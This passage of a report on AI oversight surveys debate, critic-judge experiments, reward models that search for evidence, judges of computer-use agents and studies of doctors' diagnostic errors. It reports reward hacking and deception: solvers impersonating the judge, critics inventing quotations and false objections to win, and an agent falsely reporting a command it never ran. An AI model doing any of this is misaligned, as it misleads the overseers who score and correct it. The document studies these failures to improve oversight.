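where a small ρ (rho) means a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, one error is enough, so ρ = 100. The protocol is therefore better suited to weighing many pieces of evidence than to checking a long chain of deductions. It will reject some correct arguments because they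 are unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest prover.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected. The theorem also describes what happens once both AIs play well, and training may not get them there. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading questions and found that they settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. The result is weak evidence about more capable models, because both AIs started from a Llama model with one billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

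Debate also assumes that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* questions this assumption. Two copies of the same model may well share a mistake.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate with five pairs of models. In each pair, a stronger model played both debaters and a weaker one was the judge. The proposer solved a problem, and the critic read the solution, decided for itself whether to agree, and gave its reasons. After further speeches from both sides, the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

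Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems, where a solution had to pass a set of tests. Two pairs worked on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the same problem as the debaters. The researchers hid only the tests and the correct grids, which they used for marking.

The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. *PRMBENCH* used the same kind of average for steps. If 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60%. But its F1 is 75% for correct solutions and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

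The table shows each judge's macro-F1 with four kinds of help:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
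| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 percentage points for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. For the three pairs that gained, debate lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as under consultancy.

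The extra computation did not explain the gain, at least on code. When the researchers gave the first pair's judge a second consultant instead of a critic, its score rose by only 2.1 points, which could have been due to chance. Qwen3-4B did worse with two consultants than with one.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two critic-judge pairs that did not gain from debate, the critic was no better at this than the judge was when it saw only the solution. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairs.

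The judge must also check what the critic says. A good objection to a program might give an input on which the program fails, so that the judge can work through that case. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own check. The three judges that gained had done so in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. The rate for gpt-oss-20B was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the rate for Qwen3-4B was 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate. These two judges tended to treat the critic's opinion as testimony and summarise it.

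A later update by the same team gives some reason to doubt the second condition. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge from the first pair had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Critics are more often wrong about hard problems, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic in many cases. That would also fit the first experiments, where each judge that improved ended up within three points of its critic's score.

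The judges may therefore have gained by adopting a better classifier's verdict, without becoming much better at assessing arguments. Showing the judge only the word "agree" or "disagree" would test this. If it scored as well as with the full critique, the critic's reasons would be adding little to its score.

A critic helps less when the judge is better. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that was debating, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score after debate hardly changed, but its score after consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%.

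The further speeches added almost nothing. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic could read the whole solution and go straight to the step it disputed, so this result is not strong evidence against narrowing, which needs several rounds. For a single verdict, Elasky and colleagues suggest a sequence that takes less compute: a solution, one independent critique and a judge.

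Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. General ability may also explain why only some pairs gained, since those pairs were the most capable.

The update added mathematics for three of the pairs, and debate showed gains over consultancy in five of eight comparisons. One of the new gains was on mathematics, where the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6% after debate and 68.2% after consultancy. The same judge scored 75.0% with the solution alone, so debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but did not improve on having no speeches.

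A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's benefit, because it favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 points for the first pair and by about 11 for each of the two logic pairs, so the choice of score did not produce the original gains. The same commenter pointed out that a critic who is allowed to agree is hardly an adversary. These experiments do not show what happens when a critic benefits from misleading the judge.

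### Training a critic to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a judge that sees the evidence but reasons less well than the debaters, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model. The trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking.

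The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The task was competition mathematics. The researchers compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who sees the solution | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Judge | Share of the judge's eight votes that accept the solution |
| Debate | Critic, then judge | The same share for the solver, and the rest for the critic |
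| True labels | Answer checker | Whether the final answer is correct |

A single model played both solver and critic, and training improved it in both roles. The judge never saw the correct answers, with or without a critic. The researchers used those answers only to measure how reliable the judge was.

Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

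MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means perfect verdicts, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the solver then learns to be more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.15. The solver's reward still rises, because the judge now accepts 95 solutions instead of 72.

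Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy declined from its peak. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true labels, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between no critic and true labels. Kenton and colleagues rightly give more weight to the stability than to the extra two points. On a task where nobody knows the right answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

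The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to exploit the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

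Even with the limits, the critic did not review honestly. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward came from rejections. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others complained that the question was ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The solver sometimes declared a problem flawed, although every problem had an answer. Both roles had learned to claim that information was missing when it was not, and these claims sometimes earned a reward. An overseer who used such a debate to find the cause of an error could end up looking for evidence she already had.

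When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy, but it made no difference with the ordinary judge. Rebuttals may matter most when the judge can't detect a bluff on its own.

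In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using true labels, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward depended instead on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too erratic or too unlikely to change its verdict. A critic can evidently detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

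Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of another team, which ran a similar experiment with a Qwen model. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy, since both the solver and the judge already had near-perfect scores. The other team had also cut the model's reasoning short, apparently to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues' own trials without word limits suggest that the length and style of critiques also matter.

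The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse, because it only needs correct solutions to earn more reward than wrong ones. If a critic's bluster leads the judge to reject 60% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the solver still does better by being correct. A developer who only wants a better solver might accept this, but someone who reads the critiques to find out what went wrong would often be misled.

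### Judging answers and judging inferences

The 2026 experiments show that a critic with no hidden facts to reveal can still help a weaker judge reject wrong answers. Each task included all the details specific to the problem that a solver needed, so most wrong answers must have come from faulty reasoning. Some may have come from misremembered theorems or programming rules, which this report counts as missing evidence.

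These experiments show less about whether the judge understood what was wrong. Both teams scored the judge on whether the final answer was correct, which a program could check. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore flaws in the reasoning if the final answer was right. A judge that finds a bad step in such a test still has to work out the answer, because the solver may have reached the right answer by luck. Debate theory relies only on the easier task of finding the bad step, which neither team measured separately.

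A judge who sees the same material as the debaters may still lack the evidence needed to answer the question. Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges, but they asked about little-known technologies. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Nobody can deduce the answer from the question alone, so the debaters' arguments supply facts as well as inferences, and a judge who does not know the history has to decide whose facts to believe.

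A critic that relies on a misfiled kidney test can even make the judge's verdict worse. If the judge tends to follow the critic, as Elasky and colleagues' judges seem to have done, the critic's agreement will make the judge more likely to accept the wrong dose.

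## Reward models: one score for two kinds of failure

A critic's objection gives an overseer something to check. But when developers train an AI, they usually reduce the overseer's opinion to a number, which may come from a reward model or, as in debate training, from a judge's verdict. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the hospital's AI gets a low score for recommending 500 mg, the score alone does not show whether the AI lacked the kidney test or misapplied the dosing rule.

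### What a single score rewards

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and an abstention scores 0. If the AI has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
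|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

With c = 0, a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking works this way because it gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. An AI that names a dose without a kidney test will therefore never score worse than one that asks for the test.

A larger penalty discourages guessing. Suppose 85% of the hospital's patients have healthy kidneys, so an AI that always recommends 500 mg without the test is right 85% of the time. When c = 4, its average score is 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25, so it should still guess. When c = 9, its average score is −0.5, so the AI should abstain.

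But the threshold depends only on p, not on why the AI is uncertain. An AI that has every test result but makes a mistake in 15% of its calculations also has p = 0.85, so the larger penalty would push it to abstain too, even though it would do better to check its arithmetic.

False evidence causes a different problem. Suppose a patient's kidneys filter 24 ml a minute, but the record sometimes contains another patient's result of 60 ml. The right dose is 250 mg in every row of this table:

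| Test in the record | How the AI applies the rule | Dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ml (true) | Correctly | 250 mg | 1 |
| 24 ml (true) | Backwards | 500 mg | −c |
| 60 ml (another patient's) | Correctly | 500 mg | −c |
| 60 ml (another patient's) | Backwards | 250 mg | 1 |

Sound reasoning from the false test gets the same score as bad reasoning from the true one, and bad reasoning from the false test gets full marks. If a fraction f of records contain the wrong test, an AI that applies the rule correctly will outscore one that applies it backwards by (1 − 2f)(1 + c) on average. Training therefore favours the correct rule as long as f is below one half, and a few wrong tests only slow the learning. Scoring each step would not help if developers derived the step scores from the final answer.

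### Rewarding refusals

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 1, 0 and −2, so c = 2, and answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The model had no documents to consult, so the missing evidence was facts it could not recall. It could also earn up to one point for the share of factual claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supported, and it gained a point for following the required format or lost one for not following it.

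The researchers tested the method on 300 short factual questions from a collection called SimpleQA. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

| | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% | 20.3% | 78.0% |
| After training | 1.7% | 40.7% | 57.7% |

Training replaced about a quarter of the wrong answers with refusals, without losing any correct ones. But the model still answered 59% of the questions and got about 97% of those wrong. If it had followed the incentive perfectly, it would have refused almost everything. The calculation shows which behaviour scores best, but a model may not learn it.

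One obstacle may be the training method, which has the model try each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the model doesn't refuse in any of those attempts, the method can't reinforce refusal. The model may also be poor at estimating its own chance of being right.

The reward for refusing did make a difference. When Ren and colleagues gave refusals a reward of −1, the same as for wrong answers, the trained model got 78.7% of the questions wrong. Its refusal rate rose early in training, then fell as it learned to guess.

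### Explanations that win acceptance

An overseer who scores answers often reads the AI's reasoning too, which might be expected to make errors easier to find. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with ten judges. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% right. Each judge marked the answers twice, once without the reasoning and once with it:

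| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept almost all of its own answers when it judged them. One question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's *21 Guns*. In its reasoning, the model first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story around the wrong person. A weak judge can find such a story convincing because the later steps fit together.

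Tu and colleagues conclude that the stronger judges could sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. When Claude was shown the reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, largely because it rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, and most of the answers were wrong. The average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers fell from 81% to 74%. For DeepSeek, the same average rose slightly, from 73% to 76%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong ones.

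The researchers also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false statements had a stronger effect. The judges were therefore responding to how smoothly the reasoning read as well as to whether its claims were true.

An explanation can make a judge more likely to accept an answer, even when the judge can see the evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and an answer, either with or without an explanation. The images included medical scans and charts. On average, adding an ordinary explanation reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%.

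The explanations led the judges to accept more answers overall, without clearly changing how well they told correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so looking only at accuracy would miss the problem. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones, while generic text with no details about the question slightly increased rejections. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. With most of the other judges, an AI in training could raise its reward by attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer.

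### Measuring whether an explanation helps

As with consultancy, a judge who accepts everything will look accurate if the AI is usually right. To get around this, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called balanced verifiability. A judge first sees only the question and the answer. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the judge accepts it. A judge then sees the explanation as well, and the researchers record the share of correct verdicts in each group. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four shares:

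v = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A judge who accepts everything gets 0 in the two groups of wrong answers and 1 in the two groups of correct ones, for a score of 0.5. A perfect score is 1.

The table applies the measure to Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, on school mathematics. It compares the model after training on example answers with the same model after preference training, in which it learned to favour the better-rated of two answers:

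| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Correct verdicts with it: after example training | Correct verdicts with it: after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (false positive) | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Correct | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Correct | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced verifiability | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

For the first stage, the average is (0.717 + 0.872 + 0.872 + 0.955) / 4 = 0.854. Preference training raised the model's own accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%, but its remaining wrong answers became harder to catch.

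The judges were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could reason briefly when they saw only the answer but had to respond at once when they saw the explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it produced verdicts closest to those of 19 students in a separate study. The measure does not isolate the effect of adding an explanation, because the judges' chance to reason changes too.

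The published results cover two small model families and four question sets. Preference training lowered the judges' success on wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons and raised it on correct answers in 14 of 16. This resembles the general shift towards acceptance that Cai and colleagues measured. Balanced verifiability fell on school mathematics and rose on the other three sets.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every answer more fluent and so removes cues that something is wrong. Alternatively, the better-trained model may no longer make the easy mistakes, leaving the judges with errors on harder questions.

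The same doubt applies to the comparison between models. After reading explanations by OLMo2-7B, a small model, judges still rejected 72.3% of the wrong school mathematics answers they had rejected without them. With explanations by the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, they still rejected only 26.3%. But DeepSeek-V3 got only about 4% of the questions wrong, and those questions may have been unusually hard. A strong model's errors are also not always hard to catch. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models, at 0.833.

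The researchers then tried rewriting the explanations of three small models without changing their answers. These are the ranges of change in balanced verifiability across the models and two sets of questions in each subject:

| Change to the explanation | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite it in a clearer or simpler style | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Compare it with alternative solutions and point out doubts | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
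| Mark the claims that a fact-checker rejects or cannot verify | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Comparing solutions makes sense in mathematics because a miscalculation in one attempt will often conflict with another. Checking a factual answer requires a source outside the model, because several attempts can repeat the same false belief, and a disagreement between them does not show which is right.

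That fits the distinction between faulty reasoning and missing evidence, but the experiment does not test it cleanly. The fact-checker was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not consult documents. It was also instructed to look for mistakes in calculation and logic. Some of the improvement on factual questions may therefore have come from a stronger model catching faulty reasoning, and the same help might have worked in mathematics.

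Rewriting the least confident answers to sound uncertain hardly helped. In most tests, the best policy was to rewrite all of the answers or none, which suggests that the models' confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong.

### Reward models that look things up

If a reward model lacks the facts needed to score an answer, one remedy is to let it search for them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent, which compares two answers to the same question. It first decides whether the question calls for a check of facts, of instructions such as a length limit, or of both. To check facts, it works as follows:

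1. A language model finds the factual claims on which the two answers differ.
2. It writes search queries about those differences.
3. It collects evidence from Google or from its own memory.
4. It scores each answer against the evidence.

The system then adds this score to one from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model. Checking only the differences between the two answers saves searches, but the system will miss a false claim that both make.

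The next table shows how often RewardAgent chose the better answer, using two different language models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | ArmoRM alone | GPT-4o mini: memory | GPT-4o mini: Google | Llama 3 8B: memory | Llama 3 8B: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, normal | 76.7% | 86.0% | 84.2% | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| RM-Bench chat, hard | 34.6% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 49.9% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 51.9% | 68.2% | 60.7% | 52.9% | 55.2% |

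Most of the improvement came without search. Using Google instead of memory lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, and Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results may be the cause. The exception was the weaker model on the knowledge questions, perhaps because it had more to gain from search.

The procedure seems to have mattered more. When GPT-4o mini scored the answers directly instead of finding the differences between them and checking those, its accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 68.2% to 52.9%. The model evidently had relevant knowledge that it used only when the procedure directed it to a particular claim. The procedure is similar to listing the facts before checking a clinical note.

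In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains by training a reward model to search. Their OpenReward model, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, can decide to search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before choosing between two long answers. To create training pairs, the researchers had a language model write a question from a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They automatically labelled the answer written with the document as better.

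This is how often each judge agreed with the label on new pairs of the same kind:

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no search | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with search | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs, no search | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
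| OpenReward, with search | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

Search tools alone improved GPT-4o's results but hardly changed DeepSeek's. RM-R1 is the most useful comparison for OpenReward because it is a reward model of similar size trained on the same pairs. OpenReward's average was 23 percentage points higher, although the two models also differed in their earlier training.

The labels leave some doubt about what OpenReward learned. An answer written without the document can still be right if the model already knows the facts, and the document may be irrelevant to part of the answer. DeepSeek scored 33.0% in medicine, well below chance, so it usually preferred the answer written without the document. More fluent writing may have misled it, or some of the labels may have been wrong.

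OpenReward's advantage was much smaller on existing tests. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it scored 77.7%, slightly below the 78.5% scored by RRM-7B, a model of the same size that cannot search. Hu and colleagues point out that several competing models had trained on data that overlapped with RewardBench. But search also helps less with judgements about helpfulness or style, because many of them do not depend on a missing fact.

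A judge also has to use documents properly once it has them. *ContextualJudgeBench* (2025) gives judges a question, supporting documents and two answers. The judges should first consider whether the documents justify a refusal, then whether each answer is faithful to them, and finally which answer is more complete and concise. OpenAI's o1, the best judge tested, chose the better answer in both orders of presentation only about 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. These judges had the documents but often still failed to apply the criteria.

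### A judge that sees only the end of a task

A web search cannot show a judge what happened on a particular computer. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate computers by clicking, typing and running commands. By default, each judge saw the agent's last five screenshots and a text record of its thoughts and actions. If the agent had to change a setting early in a long task, those screenshots might not show whether the change had worked.

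On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with programmed checks, the average accuracy of eight judges fell from 0.76 to 0.57 once a task ran past 16 steps. The share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence, because the last five screenshots cannot confirm that a long task is complete. A developer who used these verdicts as rewards would reward the agent for more than a third of its failed long runs.

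Their own tests complicate this explanation. On a separate set of 1,019 runs labelled by people, they varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen. Each judge's accuracy changed by only two or three percentage points, with no trend. Averaging over short and long runs could hide a benefit for the long ones, but the judges may also have made little use of the screenshots they had. Removing the text record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, much more than any change to the screenshots did.

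The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account. In one case, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appeared on the screen and produced no visible output, but the agent reported success and judges accepted the run. This was faulty reasoning, since the judges had enough evidence to doubt the claim.

Longer tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons, and the programmed checks in OSWorld are sometimes wrong. Researchers could find out how much of the drop came from missing evidence by rerunning the same judges on the long tasks with all the screenshots, or with the final state of the files and settings.

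Some judges did much better than the average. On the runs labelled by people, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%. But on 284 especially hard runs, its accuracy was 69.7%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every run.

### Separate scores in training

A developer could give an AI one score for its evidence and another for its inferences. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* does something close to this with medical answers, but uses the scores to diagnose errors rather than train a model. It is harder to establish whether training on separate scores would produce a better model.

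Ren and colleagues come closest to testing part of the idea, because they trained the same Qwen model with and without the score for supported facts. All four versions in the table also had the reward for following the format:

| Additional reward | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Correct on GPQA (hard science) | Correct on AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| Supported facts | 80.7% | 47.5% | 40.0% |
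| Correct answers and refusals | 60.7% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| Both | 57.7% | 36.9% | 33.3% |

Using the score for supported facts alone gave the best result in science but also led to more wrong answers on SimpleQA. The reward for correct answers and refusals accounts for most of the reduction in those errors. Adding the facts score reduced them slightly further in English, but on a similar set of Chinese questions the share of wrong answers was 41.0% without it and 58.3% with it. These are single runs, and the mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points there is three problems.

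Reward models that check facts have also produced somewhat better models. Peng and colleagues used RewardAgent to choose between a small model's own answers, then trained the model to prefer the chosen ones. The trained model answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 51.6% when they used ArmoRM alone. Before this training, the model scored 54.8%, so the main benefit was avoiding the loss that ArmoRM caused. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 48.5% with RewardAgent and 44.4% with ArmoRM. RewardAgent also checked whether answers followed instructions, so fact-checking may not explain the whole difference.

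Hu and colleagues did a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's average score on three tests was 45.9% before training, 47.1% after training on RM-R1's choices and 48.0% after training on OpenReward's. But OpenReward's choices brought no improvement on the trivia questions.

Giving credit for collecting evidence can also backfire. In training OpenReward itself, Hu and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing the right search tool as well as for reaching the right verdict. With no reward for using tools, the model stopped searching and relied on what it already knew. When it could earn the tool reward even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too much. The final version gave credit for the search only if the verdict was also right:

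reward = verdict score + λ × tool score, if the verdict is right

Here λ sets how much the search counts. This condition stopped the excessive searching, but it also means that a good search followed by a bad inference gets no reward. The two kinds of failure again get the same score, because scoring them fully separately gave the model an easy way to collect rewards.

These experiments provide some evidence that checking facts improves a reward. They do not show that scoring evidence and inference separately trains a better model, because none of them directly scored whether each conclusion followed from its premises. They also added their scores together before training, so a gain on one score could offset a loss on another.

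A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions. One copy would receive a single score for its final answer. The other would earn credit for requesting missing evidence and for drawing the right conclusion when the evidence was there. The hospital's developers could create these questions by removing the kidney test from some complete records. They would then know which doses the AI could work out and which it could only guess.

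## Human overseers compared with AI overseers

Many of the experiments described so far scored AI overseers against labels written by people, which assumes that people can identify the cause of an error. Medical researchers have studied this ability the longest. To avoid repeating a wrong diagnosis, a hospital has to know whether the doctor lacked a test result or misread one.

### How researchers classify doctors' errors

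For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospitals' quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error. ENTtoday (2014), a magazine for ear, nose and throat specialists, gives the breakdown:

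| What contributed to the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody's fault, such as a disease with very unusual symptoms | 7 |
| The system only, such as broken equipment or poor communication | 19 |
| The doctor's thinking only | 28 |
| Both the system and the doctor's thinking | 46 |

The researchers divided errors in doctors' thinking into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis (drawing the wrong conclusion from the information). Faulty synthesis was involved in 83% of 321 such errors. The most common cause was premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others. Lack of knowledge was uncommon.

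Faulty synthesis roughly corresponds to faulty reasoning, while the other two categories leave the doctor with missing evidence. The 83% excludes system failures, which can also cause missing evidence, as when a test result gets lost between two departments. It therefore doesn't mean that faulty reasoning caused 83% of the wrong diagnoses. The researchers also found an average of 5.9 contributing factors per case, excluding the seven cases that were nobody's fault, so most of these errors had no single cause.

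Bad reasoning can lead to missing evidence. For example, a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may never order the test that would refute it. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* tracked which findings each student chose to look at in simulated cases. One patient had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and students could solve the case only by looking at the heart ultrasound. When a student skipped a vital examination, the researchers used the student's reasoning to work out why. Some didn't know which examination they needed, some didn't see that it mattered for this patient, and some had never considered the relevant disease.

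*Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, which tested doctors and other providers in the Philippines, divides these errors differently, separating failures to gather information from failures to draw the right inference. Not asking about earlier pregnancies is a failure to gather information. Not ordering a blood test for a pale patient counts as a failure of inference because the paleness should have prompted the test, even though the provider also ends up without the evidence.

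Unlike these researchers, an overseer investigating an AI can rerun it with the missing test added. A doctor who knows the diagnosis can't forget it and try again.

### Agreement and hindsight

Experts who can reliably identify bad reasoning should agree about where it occurs. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and choose from a list the reasoning biases they saw. Agreement on individual biases was hardly better than chance, at 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

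The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, which Graber founded, so they probably knew more about such biases than most doctors. But Zwaan and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, and telling one named bias from another is harder than telling a missing test from a misread one. Physicians might agree much more often on whether a test was missing or misread. The study also had no answer key, so it could measure whether physicians gave the same explanation but not whether that explanation was right.

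Knowing how a case ended strongly affected how many biases the physicians reported. They reported an average of 1.75 in the half of cases where the outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct, and 3.45 in the half where it implied that the diagnosis was wrong. The reviewers in the 2005 study knew that every diagnosis in their collection was wrong, so hindsight may have led them to see more faulty synthesis than there was.

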